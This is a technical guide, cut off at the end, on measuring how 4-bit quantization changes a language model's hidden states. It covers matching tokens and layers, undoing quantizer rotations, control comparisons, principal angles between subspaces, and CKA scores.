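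A bf16 copy of a model released with 4-bit weights may be available, but it isn't necessarily the unquantized original. For example, a fine-tuning recipe from NVIDIA begins by converting the MXFP4 weights of gpt-oss to bf16. Since bf16 can normally store MXFP4 weights exactly, the conversion changes the storage format but not the values. Comparing this copy with the MXFP4 release would give a nearly perfect similarity score but no evidence about the effects of 4-bit rounding.

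Training software often keeps more precise weights than the ones it uses in matrix multiplications. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model trained with NVFP4 matrix multiplications for about 4.5 trillion tokens, with its weights kept in bf16 and a master copy in 32-bit. Anyone with those bf16 weights can run the model with and without the NVFP4 rounding. This gives a genuine pair, but the model learned with the rounding in place, so the experiment tests the effect of removing it. Training then continued in bf16 to about 6 trillion tokens in total, so comparing the finished model with the last NVFP4 checkpoint would mix a change of precision with about 1.5 trillion tokens of extra training.

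### What to record about the quantized checkpoint

For a PTQ pair, the record should include the format, the rounding method, the group size, the matrices left in 16 bits and whether the model also rounds its activations. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ fit their adjustments to sample text called calibration data, so the record should also include its source, amount and random seed. *Qwen3-8B-NVFP4* was calibrated on 128 samples of up to 2,048 tokens, with seed 3407.

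The error from integer quantization also depends on whether the grid is symmetric around zero. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, give the example of weights between −0.8 and 1.2. A symmetric grid must cover −1.2 to 1.2, which makes its steps 1.2 times as wide and the variance of the rounding error 1.44 times as large. When they compared the two kinds of 4-bit grid on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the symmetric grid changed the top token up to three times as often as the asymmetric one at positions where the original model was most confident.

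A checkpoint can run at a different precision than its label indicates, because the precision also depends on the kernel, the low-level program that carries out the matrix multiplications. *Qwen3-8B-NVFP4* is a W4A4 checkpoint (4-bit weights and activations), but on some machines the serving software vLLM may run it through Marlin, a kernel that uses 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations (W4A16). The outputs then differ slightly from those of the native 4-bit path. The serving log shows which kernel was used.

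One way to avoid differences between kernels is to simulate the quantization. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Precision on Demand*, round the weights, write the rounded values back into bf16 tensors and run both versions with the same code. This isolates the effect of rounding the weights but doesn't test the deployed kernel's arithmetic, so a study of a deployed model should also run some of its texts through the real serving software.

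### The same tokens at the same place

Both checkpoints must process exactly the same sequence of tokens. If each generates its own text, the two texts usually diverge within a few words, and the comparison is no longer fair.

Khan and colleagues measured how quickly the outputs of 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen3-0.6B diverge on school maths problems. When both versions read solutions written by the 8-bit version, their top tokens differed at only 3.79% of positions. But when the 4-bit version wrote its own solutions, the median position of the first different token was 2. If the differences were evenly spread, half of its solutions would still match the 8-bit version's after about 17 tokens. In one problem, the 8-bit version continued "Billy" with "helps" and the 4-bit version with "can". After such a split, hidden states at the same position belong to different sentences, so the distance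 between them reflects the wording as well as the rounding.

*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) points out that the new text can be different without being wrong. The differences are also systematic. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared output probabilities on identical text and found that they diverged most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". With 3-bit AWQ, the quantized model also wrote more of these words relative to mathematical content. An average over text that each model wrote itself could therefore shift simply because the quantized model uses these words more often.

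To compare the checkpoints on identical text, a researcher can generate each text once, save it and run both checkpoints over the saved copy. The quantized model can generate the text if the researcher wants to study the contexts that model reaches in use.

The saved copy should consist of token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens, since similar strings can split into different tokens. *TokDrift* (2025) tested small changes to the spacing and naming in program code. The hidden states before and after such a change had a cosine similarity near zero at the input layer, and for some spacing changes the similarity stayed low in the middle layers. A different chat template or an extra start token can have a similar effect, so it helps to check that the two lists of IDs are identical before recording anything.

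Layers also need to be matched, because software libraries number them differently. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) read Llama 3.2 3B through two libraries, TransformerLens and Hugging Face transformers. The output of block 11 in TransformerLens is entry 12 in the Hugging Face list of hidden states, because entry 0 holds the embeddings. Once the layers were matched, the vectors from the two libraries had a mean cosine similarity of 0.999998. In many Hugging Face models, the last entry is also taken after the final normalization, unlike the others.

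The study should either choose the layers in advance, using only the bf16 checkpoint, or record all of them. If it picks the "best" layer separately for each checkpoint, a tiny change in the ranking of layers can lead it to compare layer 13 in one with layer 20 in the other. Token positions must also be the same for both checkpoints and exclude padding, whether the study uses the last token of a prompt or every token in it.

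### A warning from emotion vectors

Jeong's paper also compares emotion vectors at two precisions, fp16 (another 16-bit format) and INT8. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote short stories for each of 20 emotions. The study averaged the hidden states for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for neutral stories to get one vector per emotion. It then ranked the 190 pairs of emotions by similarity at each precision and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.215 for Mistral and 0.527 for Llama, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Jeong concludes that quantization "fundamentally rearranges" Mistral's emotion geometry.

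The INT8 vectors came from an earlier study by the same author, and the new fp16 run copied eight of its settings:

- five story templates with ten generations each
- greedy decoding, which always picks the top token
- a limit of 256 new tokens
- a reading position halfway through the generated text
- the middle layer
- the chat template
- the formula for the vectors
- ten neutral stories as the baseline

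This list does not include the text. Each run took its hidden states from the midpoint of a story the model had just generated, so once the two versions of a story diverge, the midpoints fall on different words in different sentences. The effective sample may also be smaller than 50 stories per emotion. Greedy decoding should give practically the same story every time for the same prompt, so unless the prompts varied within a template, there are about five distinct stories per emotion.

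Jeong does not report a second fp16 run, which would have shown how well these vectors agree when the precision stays the same. The procedure seems fragile, since changing the eight settings within the story-writing method reduced the correlation to 0.019 for Mistral and 0.033 for Llama. The paper labels one of the two runs in this test as INT8 in the main text but as fp16 in a figure caption. The caption is more likely to be right, because the INT8 run described above would have given correlations of 0.215 and 0.527 again.

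Another number in the paper counts against blaming INT8 for the Mistral result. Jeong also extracted fp16 vectors from fixed passages that the models only read. Mistral's INT8 story vectors correlated 0.409 with these, better than the 0.215 they reached with the matching fp16 stories. If INT8 had wiped out most of the structure, it is hard to see why the INT8 vectors would resemble any fp16 vectors that well. The fp16 story vectors, which correlated only 0.091 with the fixed-passage ones, look like the odd ones out. (In Llama the matching stories agreed best, as one would expect.)

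The experiment shows that emotion vectors taken from self-written stories are not interchangeable between the two precisions, but it can't show how far INT8 moves the hidden states for a given text. Saving the fp16 stories and running both versions over them would measure that shift.

### Shared coordinates, and quantizers that rotate them

The two checkpoints of a PTQ pair normally share the same coordinates, so it would be a mistake to fit a rotation to align their hidden states before subtracting them. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, and fitting one to a few thousand tokens can hide part of the error caused by quantization.

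The exception is a quantizer that rotates the residual stream, as *QuaRot* does. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) learns this rotation instead of drawing it at random, and uses up to three more inside the attention and MLP blocks. The inner rotations cancel within their block, so only the one on the residual stream, called R₁, changes the hidden states between layers. R₁ has to be the same throughout the network because each layer adds its update to the vector it received (*ConQuR*, 2026). *LIRQuant* (2026) also keeps the whole stream rotated.

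The word "rotation" in a model's description is not enough to identify this case. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), the model rotates a layer's input just before quantizing it and undoes the rotation immediately afterwards, so the stream keeps its usual coordinates. The tools covered in vLLM's *Applying Transforms to Improve Quantization Accuracy* support SpinQuant-style transforms as well as QuIP-style ones, which the model undoes as it runs. The quantization recipe should name the type.

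A rotation can make two equivalent states look very different. Take a hidden state h = (8, 0) and the rotation

Q = (1/√2) × [1 1; 1 −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The rotated state hQ is about (5.66, 5.66), and its cosine similarity with h is only 0.71, although no information is lost. Multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ gives (8, 0) again. With a real model, the steps are as follows:

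1. Compare the vectors that enter the first layer. In an ordinary PTQ pair with unrounded embeddings, they are identical. If they differ but have the same lengths and the same inner products with one another, the stream is probably rotated.
2. Get Q from the quantization recipe, or recover it from the embeddings. *PrismQuant* (2026) notes that the embedding matrix changes along with the rest of the network. If E holds the original embeddings and E′ = EQ the rotated ones, a singular value decomposition EᵀE′ = UΣVᵀ gives Q = UVᵀ.
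3. Multiply every recorded hidden state by Qᵀ.

Recovering Q this way avoids the problem with fitted alignments, because no rounding error has entered the hidden states before the first layer. The vocabulary also usually has far more tokens than the embeddings have dimensions, so the embeddings determine Q fully.

Hidden states are easiest to compare before normalization. These methods merge the normalization multipliers into the weights, so the rotated model's states lack them after normalization, even when Qᵀ has undone the rotation. A good test of the whole procedure is to rotate the bf16 model without rounding it, then apply Qᵀ to its states. They should match the original ones almost exactly.

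The choice of rotation also affects how much damage rounding does. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations on a W4A4 version of LLaMA-2 7B, and the best and worst differed by 13 points in average accuracy. The rotation's random seed should therefore be recorded, and a result for one rotated checkpoint may not hold for another.

### Controls

A useful comparison measures how large the difference between two checkpoints' hidden states is relative to other differences of known origin. Showing only that the states differ is not enough, since even 8-bit quantization leaves a clear trace. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) describes a linear classifier that predicted from a prompt's last hidden state whether it came from a 16-, 8- or 4-bit model. At the embeddings, the classifier did no better than chance, as expected with identical inputs. After the first quantized layer, it was almost always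 right, even with all information about the vectors' lengths removed.

| Control | Explanation it helps to rule out | Result to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Second bf16 run, with another batch size or software | The difference comes from ordinary arithmetic | The two bf16 runs differ about as much as bf16 and 4-bit |
| bf16 run on a second sample of text | The score depends on the choice of texts | The score varies more between samples than between checkpoints |
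| 8-bit version | The set-up contains a mistake, such as mismatched layers | The 8-bit version differs as much as the 4-bit one |
| 3-bit or 2-bit version | The measure can't detect serious damage | A broken model still scores as very similar |
| Random weight noise of equal size | Rounding has an effect of its own | Noise changes the score as much as rounding does |

The first two controls give the noise floor, the difference a measure shows when nothing of interest has changed. A repeat on the same machine with the same settings may give identical numbers, so the second run should vary something harmless. If the quantized model runs in different software, the second bf16 run should use that software. Jeong's vectors from two libraries had a cosine similarity of 0.999998, which corresponds to a relative difference of about 0.2%, roughly a hundredth of the 4-bit error in Qwen3-32B. Those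 vectors were averages over several passages, so vectors for single tokens may differ more.

The second text sample provides a scale for judging the size of the 4-bit difference. For example, the main subspaces might overlap by 0.95 between two text samples run through the bf16 checkpoint, and by 0.97 between the bf16 and 4-bit checkpoints on the same text. The 4-bit difference may still be real, because the paired design removes the variation between texts. But it is smaller than that variation, which few people would call damage to the model.

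The remaining controls form a scale of increasing damage. Khan, L and Misri (2026) built such a scale for multiple-choice questions in *Bits or permutations?*, using round-to-nearest quantization with groups of 64 weights. For the noise versions, they measured the typical size of the rounding error in each group and replaced the error with random noise of that size. The table gives their results for Qwen3-0.6B. Letter bias measures how unevenly the model chooses among the four answer letters when the options rotate through all positions, with 0 meaning no preference.

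| Version | Error relative to the weights | Accuracy (chance is 25%) | Letter bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | none | 49.4% | 0.15 |
| 8-bit | 0.6% | 48.7% | 0.17 |
| 6-bit | 2.5% | 51.2% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 11% | 35.1% | 0.53 |
| Noise of 4-bit size, two draws | 11% | 38.6%, 33.4% | 0.15, 0.37 |
| 3-bit | 26% | 25.4% | 0.62 |
| Noise of 3-bit size, two draws | 26% | 25.7%, 24.8% | 0.45, 0.24 |

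The 3-bit version works as a positive control because it does no better than guessing. A geometric measure that still rates it as nearly identical to the original is of little use. With a larger model or a better rounding method, 3 bits may do too little damage, and the control should use 2 bits instead. The 8-bit row is also relevant to Jeong's result. That study used different models and a different quantizer, but errors well below 1% of the weights seem unlikely to erase most of a model's emotion geometry.

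The noise rows show why one draw is not enough. The second draw gave a letter bias of 0.37, but from the first draw alone, one would conclude that 4-bit rounding creates a strong bias and that noise of the same size creates none. Khan and colleagues call the control inconclusive. Several draws would show the range of bias that chance alone produces.

Noise of the same size as the weight error is a natural control for round-to-nearest quantization. It is a less natural control for GPTQ, where it would be fairer to match the noise to the error in each layer's output.

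### Which texts, and how many tokens

The texts should include both general prose and material on the behaviour of interest, because 4-bit quantization damages some abilities more than others. For *Qwen3-8B-NVFP4*, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 91.8% to 86.6%, while the score on a programming test went from 63.4% to 65.2%, a change well within the test's margin of error. Testing only on encyclopedia articles could easily miss a problem with arithmetic. To test whether a refusal direction survives quantization, researchers need harmful and harmless requests in the model's chat format, and should read the hidden states at the positions where the direction will be used.

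None of the test texts should come from the calibration data. Liu and colleagues fitted both their rotations and their GPTQ rounding to samples from WikiText-2. Hidden states may therefore look better preserved on Wikipedia articles than on other kinds of text, so at least one test set should come from a different source.

An average over all positions can also hide the ones that matter most for the output. In the replay by Khan and colleagues, 94% of the changes in the top token occurred at the 15% of positions with the smallest gap between the top two scores. The hidden-state error at such positions is worth reporting separately. So is the error at the first token in a text, whose hidden-state vector is often far longer than the rest and can dominate an average.

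The number of tokens a study needs depends on the measure. A sample of *n* hidden states spans at most *n* − 1 dimensions around its mean, so 500 tokens cannot fully describe a cloud of states in 4,096 dimensions. Tokens from the same text also tend to be similar, so 10,000 tokens from 200 texts are more informative than 10,000 from five. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* averages within each text and then across texts, so that long documents don't count for more than short ones.

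A practical rule is to keep adding texts until the scores from two separate bf16 samples stabilize. Studying the rare positions with extreme errors requires more text, since 10,000 tokens may contain only about 28 of them.

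## Comparing the main subspaces with principal angles

*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 main directions, out of roughly 5,000 dimensions, accounted for 40 to 90% of the variation in the hidden states of six open models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. Principal angles measure how far the main directions of a 4-bit model, taken together, have tilted away from those of the bf16 model.

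### From hidden states to angles

The calculation starts from the tables H and H′ for one layer, with one row per token, and a chosen number of directions *k*.

1. Centre each table by subtracting its own average row from every row.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each centred table. For the bf16 model this is H = UΣVᵀ, and the first *k* columns of V are the perpendicular unit vectors along which the hidden states vary most. Together they form a *d* × *k* matrix Vₖ. The quantized model's table gives V′ₖ in the same way.
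3. Multiply the two: M = VₖᵀV′ₖ. Each entry of this *k* × *k* matrix is the cosine of the angle between one bf16 direction and one 4-bit direction.
4. Compute the singular values of M, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₖ. They are the cosines of the principal angles, so θᵢ = arccos σᵢ. (Numerical error can push a value slightly above 1, so it is worth capping them at 1 first.)

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) centre their data so that the components reflect how the vectors vary around their average. Without centring, a long average vector would dominate the top component of both models and produce one cosine close to 1, whatever else had changed.

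Step 4 is needed because comparing the bf16 and 4-bit components rank by rank can show a difference between identical subspaces. If two components trade ranks, each is perpendicular to its new counterpart even though the subspace hasn't changed. The singular values of M don't depend on how the components are ordered or mixed. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (Fang, Tzou and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent geometric definition. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until no dimensions remain.

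The subspace overlap is the mean squared cosine, which is also how Sharma and colleagues define it:

overlap = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ²) / k.

The score is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Multiplying it by *k* gives a rough count of shared dimensions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows that the count is exact when both subspaces take their basis vectors from the same set of perpendicular vectors.

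### Why to report every angle

Suppose *k* is 3 and the singular values of M are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30.

| Cosine | Angle | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.980 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.903 |
| 0.30 | 73° | 0.090 |

The overlap is 1.973 / 3, or 0.66. Two of the directions are mostly preserved, but only 9% of the squared length of the last one lies in the 4-bit subspace. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes an angle near 90° as a direction that is present in one subspace and "nearly absent from the other", and the last angle here, 73°, is fairly close to that. The overlap would also be 0.66 if all three directions had tilted by just under 36°, but then none of them would be nearly lost.

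The mean overlap becomes less sensitive to the loss of a single direction as *k* grows. With 50 directions, if one is lost completely and the other 49 are kept perfectly, the overlap is still 0.98. A study should therefore report or plot all the angles and state the largest one separately.

Readers can also use the list of angles to compute whichever summary score they prefer, so there is no need to argue about which is best. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), for instance, uses the mean angle, which would be 33° here. According to *Uncertainty quantification for complex systems with very high dimensional response* (2017), Ye and Lim showed that any distance between two subspaces of equal dimension is a function of the principal angles if it depends only on the subspaces' relative position.

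### Subspaces of weights and subspaces of hidden states

Some studies apply principal angles to weight matrices instead of hidden states. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measured the angles between the singular vectors of models' weights before and after further training. In the first layer's up-projection matrix, the angles were around 25 to 30° for the leading vectors and rose towards 90° for the last ones.

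The same comparison between a bf16 weight matrix and its NVFP4 version would need no text, but it wouldn't reliably show how much the hidden states change. A weight matrix's leading singular vectors are the directions it stretches most, whether or not any hidden state points that way. Suppose a matrix stretches direction *a* by a factor of 10 and leaves direction *b* unchanged. If its inputs have a spread of 1 along *a* and 100 along *b*, its outputs have a spread of 10 from *a* and 100 from *b*. Most of the variation in the outputs then comes from *b*, even though *a* is the matrix's top singular vector. Rounding could tilt that vector considerably with little effect on the hidden states, or leave it in place while damaging the matrix's response to *b*.

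*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) warns of this problem when comparing attention heads, because "the network does not use every subspace equally". It finds the principal axes of the recorded activations and scales the weight matrices along each axis by how much the activations vary there. This still compares weights, but directions in which activations vary more on real text count for more. For a claim about hidden states, it is simpler to record and compare them directly.

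### Chance level and noise floor

Two random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space have an average overlap of *k*/*d*. The squared components of a random unit vector add up to 1 and are equal on average, so any *k* of them add up to *k*/*d* on average. For 64 directions in a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, that is 0.016. When *k* equals *d*, both subspaces are the entire space, so the overlap is 1 for any two models.

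*PLoQ* (2026), which proposes a 4-bit format for activations, provides a check on this formula. For each prompt given to Llama-3.2-1B, it finds 32 main directions after removing 224 that are common in general text. For inputs with 2,048 dimensions, this leaves 1,824, so the overlap expected by chance is 32 / 1,824, or 1.8%. The measured overlap between random subspaces was also 1.8%, and the subspaces of two real prompts overlapped by only 3.4 to 5.6%. Most of what remains after removing the common directions is therefore specific to the prompt, so a subspace estimated from a handful of prompts reflects those prompts more than the model.

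Two versions of the same model have nearly the same weights, so beating the chance level is a very weak test. An overlap of 0.16 at *k* = 64 would be ten times the chance level, yet the 4-bit model would have lost 84% of the bf16 subspace.

Two subspaces can overlap far more than expected by chance and still be mostly different. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives an example from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One 8-dimensional subspace, the persona subspace, captured the difference between describing the speaker as reckless and as cautious, and another, the style subspace, captured differences of style. Their overlap was 0.182, more than 100 times the chance level of about 0.0016. Nadaf still treats them as distinct because about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace.

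The angles between the bf16 and 4-bit subspaces are best judged against a noise floor, the angles between the bf16 model's top *k* directions in two separate samples of text. If the largest angle is 12° between the two samples and 14° between bf16 and 4 bits, the effect of quantization is hard to distinguish from that of a change of text. If the bf16-to-4-bit angle is 50° instead, quantization has clearly moved the subspace.

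Varshney made this kind of comparison for a single direction (*k* = 1), the one that separates harmful from harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The full-precision and 4-bit versions of the direction had a cosine of 0.9647, an angle of about 15°. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from separate halves of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.9803, or about 11°. The difference between the two cosines was more than twice the spread over 200 random splits, so Varshney concludes that the direction had rotated. Both cosines would have looked nearly perfect if compared only with the chance level.

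Varshney measures the floor inside the quantized model because rounding adds an error that varies from prompt to prompt, which can make the 4-bit estimate noisier than the original. The same argument applies to whole subspaces. Measuring the floor in both checkpoints takes little compute, and if the 4-bit floor is much higher, part of the apparent tilt is estimation noise.

Estimating the subspaces from more text lowers the floor. Fang and colleagues estimated the subspace of low-variance directions in Qwen2.5-3B from different numbers of worked maths solutions and compared each estimate with one from 4,096 solutions. For most layers, the similarity had largely stabilized by 512 solutions. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues, 2026) split a set of speakers into separate groups and measured the principal angles between the subspaces of their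 speech features. The angles shrank in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of speakers. If the same rule holds for texts, halving the floor's angles would take four times as many texts.

### When two variances are nearly equal

Principal angles can also be large for a reason that has little to do with damage. Let C be the covariance matrix of the bf16 hidden states. Its eigenvectors are the main directions, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along them. Consider just two directions, with variances of 1.00 and 0.99, and suppose that quantization introduces a small covariance of 0.01 between them:

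C = [1.00 0; 0 0.99] and C′ = [1.00 0.01; 0.01 0.99].

The top direction turns by an angle θ given by

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01 / (1.00 − 0.99) = 2,

so θ is about 32°. If the variances are 1.00 and 0.50, the same change gives tan 2θ = 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04, and the top direction turns by only 1.1°. In the near-tie, the cloud is almost circular, so a tiny change is enough to move its longest axis.

The Davis–Kahan theorem, which Chandler Davis and William Kahan published in 1970, extends this to any number of dimensions. One common form of it is

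sin θ_max ≤ 2‖C′ − C‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁),

where θ_max is the largest principal angle and ‖C′ − C‖ is the largest change in variance along any single direction. The denominator is the gap between the last variance inside the subspace and the first one outside it. With a gap of 0.50, the example gives a bound of 0.04, or 2.3°, about twice the true angle. With a gap of 0.01 the bound is 2, which rules out nothing because a sine can't exceed 1. A small gap allows a large turn, but it doesn't guarantee one.

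A further number shows whether a large turn matters. Compute how much of the bf16 model's variance the 4-bit subspace captures, as a share of what the best *k* directions capture:

captured share = trace(V′ₖᵀ C V′ₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₖ).

In the near-tie, the overlap at *k* = 1 is only 0.72, but the new direction captures 99.7% as much variance as the old one. With variances of 1.00 and 0.50, the same 32° turn would have lowered the captured share to 86%. A low overlap with a captured share close to 100% therefore indicates a near-tie, while low values for both indicate that the 4-bit model's variation has moved to other directions.

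### Choosing the number of directions

The theorem suggests placing the cut where the variances drop sharply. Suppose the six largest variances are 40, 22, 9, 8.5, 8.3 and 3.1, and quantization changes the variance along any direction by at most 0.5.

| k | Gap to the next variance | Upper limit on the largest angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 3° |
| 2 | 13 | 4° |
| 3 | 0.5 | none |
| 4 | 0.2 | none |
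| 5 | 5.2 | 11° |

Here, 1, 2 and 5 are sensible choices for *k*. Cutting at 3 or 4 would separate directions with nearly the same variance, so the largest angle could take any value. The choice should depend only on the bf16 spectrum, and *k* should be the same for both checkpoints, so that nobody can pick the value that gives the most attractive result.

The variances of real hidden states often decline smoothly, with no obvious gap after the first few to show how many directions to keep. A common alternative is to keep enough directions to reach a fixed share of the total variance, but this can keep so many that the comparison is almost meaningless. Fang and colleagues used a 99% threshold, for a different purpose. At the inputs to the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-3B, which have 2,048 dimensions, they kept 670 directions in layer 0 and 1,655 in layer 30. Two random subspaces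 would overlap by 0.33 at the layer 0 size and 0.81 at the layer 30 size, so a seemingly high overlap of 0.85 in layer 30 would be close to chance.

If there is no clear gap, it is better to sweep *k* over a wide range, such as 1, 2, 4, ..., 256, and plot the overlap next to the noise floor and *k*/*d*. A dip that appears at one value of *k* and disappears at the next probably comes from a near-tie. An overlap that stays below the floor across many values is much stronger evidence of a change. *CERSA* (2026) ran such a sweep on the weight matrices of an image model before and after fine-tuning, and found that their similarity did not depend on a particular choice of *k*.

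Comparing subspaces of different sizes can help explain a large angle. In the example with cosines of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30, one could compare the top three bf16 directions with the top six 4-bit directions. If the largest angle falls from 73° to 10°, the missing direction is still present in the 4-bit model but ranks a few places lower. If it stays near 73°, either the 4-bit model varies much less along that direction or other directions now have more variance and have pushed it out of the top six. When the sizes differ, Sharma and colleagues divide the sum of squared cosines by the smaller dimension, which makes the chance level the larger dimension divided by *d*.

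### Changes that leave the angles at zero

Principal angles compare two subspaces and nothing else. Several kinds of damage can leave them unchanged, and each needs a separate check.

**Movement within the subspace.** If quantization halves the spread along the top direction without changing the set of top *k* directions, every principal angle stays at zero. The same is true if two tokens exchange their positions within the subspace. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* therefore pairs the angles with a CKA score computed on the projected hidden states, which compares how the examples are arranged. Two versions of one model allow a stricter check, because they share coordinates. Project both centred tables onto Vₖ and compare them row by row:

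error within the subspace = ‖(H′ − H)Vₖ‖ / ‖HVₖ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

This check also catches evenly spread noise, which principal angles can miss. If the errors in the hidden states are unrelated to the states themselves and equally strong in every direction, they add the same amount c to every variance. Then C′ = C + cI, where I is the identity matrix, and C′ has the same eigenvectors as C. With enough tokens, all the principal angles would be close to zero even though every token's hidden state had moved. The final hidden states of Qwen3-32B turned by 12.5° on average, but their main subspaces before and after quantization could still overlap almost perfectly.

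A property that a probe reads may lie along a direction with too little variance to be in the top *k*. Zhou and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.3 between the main directions of the 4-bit error and those of the hidden states. On average, about 70% of the squared length of each error direction therefore lay outside the top 50 hidden-state directions, and a comparison of the top 50 would not detect that part.

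The remedy is to test each direction of interest separately. For a probe direction *w*, this means dividing the standard deviation of the hidden error along *w* by the standard deviation of the bf16 hidden states along *w*. An error of 0.4 is negligible where the hidden states have a standard deviation of 20 (a ratio of 2%), but it is nearly as large as the signal where their standard deviation is 0.5 (80%).

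One experiment suggests that protecting one important set of directions does not necessarily protect another. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* describes a quantizer that keeps the directions with the most effect on the model's loss at high precision and rounds the others more coarsely. At an average of three bits, this gave a perplexity of 324, compared with 1,311 for uniform rounding and 21.6 for the original model. But its score for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, was only 0.007, compared with 0.001 for uniform rounding. Both quantized versions were badly damaged, so the experiment provides little evidence about milder damage. The quantizer also selected directions by their effect on the loss, and these may not be the directions with the most variance.

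Principal angles don't detect a shift in the average hidden state, because centring removes each model's own mean. If quantization added the same vector to every hidden state, all the angles would be zero at every *k*. Such a shift matters in practice because it can push all of a probe's scores past a fixed threshold.

*Anosognosia in LLMs* gives indirect evidence that such shifts occur. Its linear classifier separated 16-, 8- and 4-bit hidden states almost perfectly, and was still right more than 80% of the time in the last third of the layers. A linear classifier can do this well only if the groups barely overlap along some directions, and so have clearly different averages there. Hidden states probably vary little along these directions, because a small offset stands out more where there is less variation. The paper doesn't compare subspaces, but centring the hidden states and keeping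 only the top *k* directions would each tend to remove this difference.

A comparison should report the difference between the bf16 and 4-bit mean vectors before discarding the means. The length of this difference is easiest to judge relative to the typical distance of a bf16 hidden state from the bf16 mean. The comparison should also measure the difference along each probe direction against the spread of the hidden states in that direction.

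### What is known about 4-bit models

Nobody seems to have published the principal angles between the hidden states of a bf16 model and its 4-bit version, although new quantization papers appear so often that it would be easy to miss one. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), which is about preserving internal geometry in NVFP4 models, uses CKA instead.

The closest result comes from the factual-recall study by Zhou and colleagues, which compared the fp16 model with GPTQ versions that used groups of 128 weights. Its similarity score for the top 50 directions, which has the same formula as the subspace overlap, was above 0.8 at 4 bits and near zero at 2 bits. These scores are for the 2,116 facts that the fp16 model recalled and the 4-bit model got wrong. The results for the 5,661 facts that both models recalled were consistent with them.

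The near-zero result at 2 bits shows that the measure responds to a real collapse. The 4-bit figure is harder to interpret, because an overlap of 0.8 could mean that all 50 directions have tilted by about 27°, or that 40 are intact and 10 have disappeared. Zhou and colleagues give neither the individual angles nor a noise floor. They chose 50 directions because these captured more than 90% of the "spectral energy", but they do not mention centring the data. If they did not, part of that energy comes from the average hidden state rather than from variation around it.

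The result may also not hold for ordinary prose, where the overlap could be higher or lower. The prompts cover 39 kinds of fact, each with one fixed sentence template. Differences between the 39 groups can span up to 38 directions, so much of the 50-dimensional subspace may encode which kind of fact a prompt is about.

A simple test would remove much of this uncertainty. Splitting the 5,661 facts into random halves and comparing the fp16 model's top 50 directions in each would give a noise floor. If the halves overlapped by 0.82, a 4-bit overlap just above 0.8 would be close to what sampling noise alone produces. If they overlapped by 0.99, the 4-bit model would have lost a noticeable part of its main subspace.

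## Scores for the whole space: CKA and its relatives

Principal angles can't detect tokens changing places within the main subspace. Another family of scores compares the positions of all the tokens in all *d* dimensions at once and returns a single number. Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) is the most common.

### How linear CKA works

Start from the centred tables H and H′ for one layer. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define the score as

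CKA = ‖HᵀH′‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ ‖H′ᵀH′‖),

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1.

The matrix HHᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of token vectors, so it shows how the tokens lie relative to one another. CKA is the cosine similarity between HHᵀ and H′H′ᵀ, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers.

The four tokens from the first section are A at (2, 0), B at (−2, 0), C at (0, 1) and D at (0, −1). If A and C swap positions, ‖HᵀH′‖² is 25 and each factor in the denominator is √68, so the CKA score is 25/68, or about 0.37. If all four points instead rotate together by any angle, the score is 1, because a rotation doesn't change the inner products between tokens. Changing the overall scale doesn't affect the score either, because the denominator cancels it. Nor does shifting every token by the same vector, because centring removes the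 shift.

Kornblith and colleagues also write the score in terms of variances:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ λ′ⱼ²)).

Here λᵢ is the variance along the bf16 model's main direction *i*, and uᵢ lists the tokens' positions along that direction, scaled to length 1. The score weights each match between two directions by the product of their variances, so a direction with 100 times the variance of another has about 10,000 times the influence.

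### Three related scores

**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** is the distance between the two clouds after the best possible rotation or reflection of one of them:

distance² = min over Q of ‖HQ − H′‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖H′‖² − 2 s,

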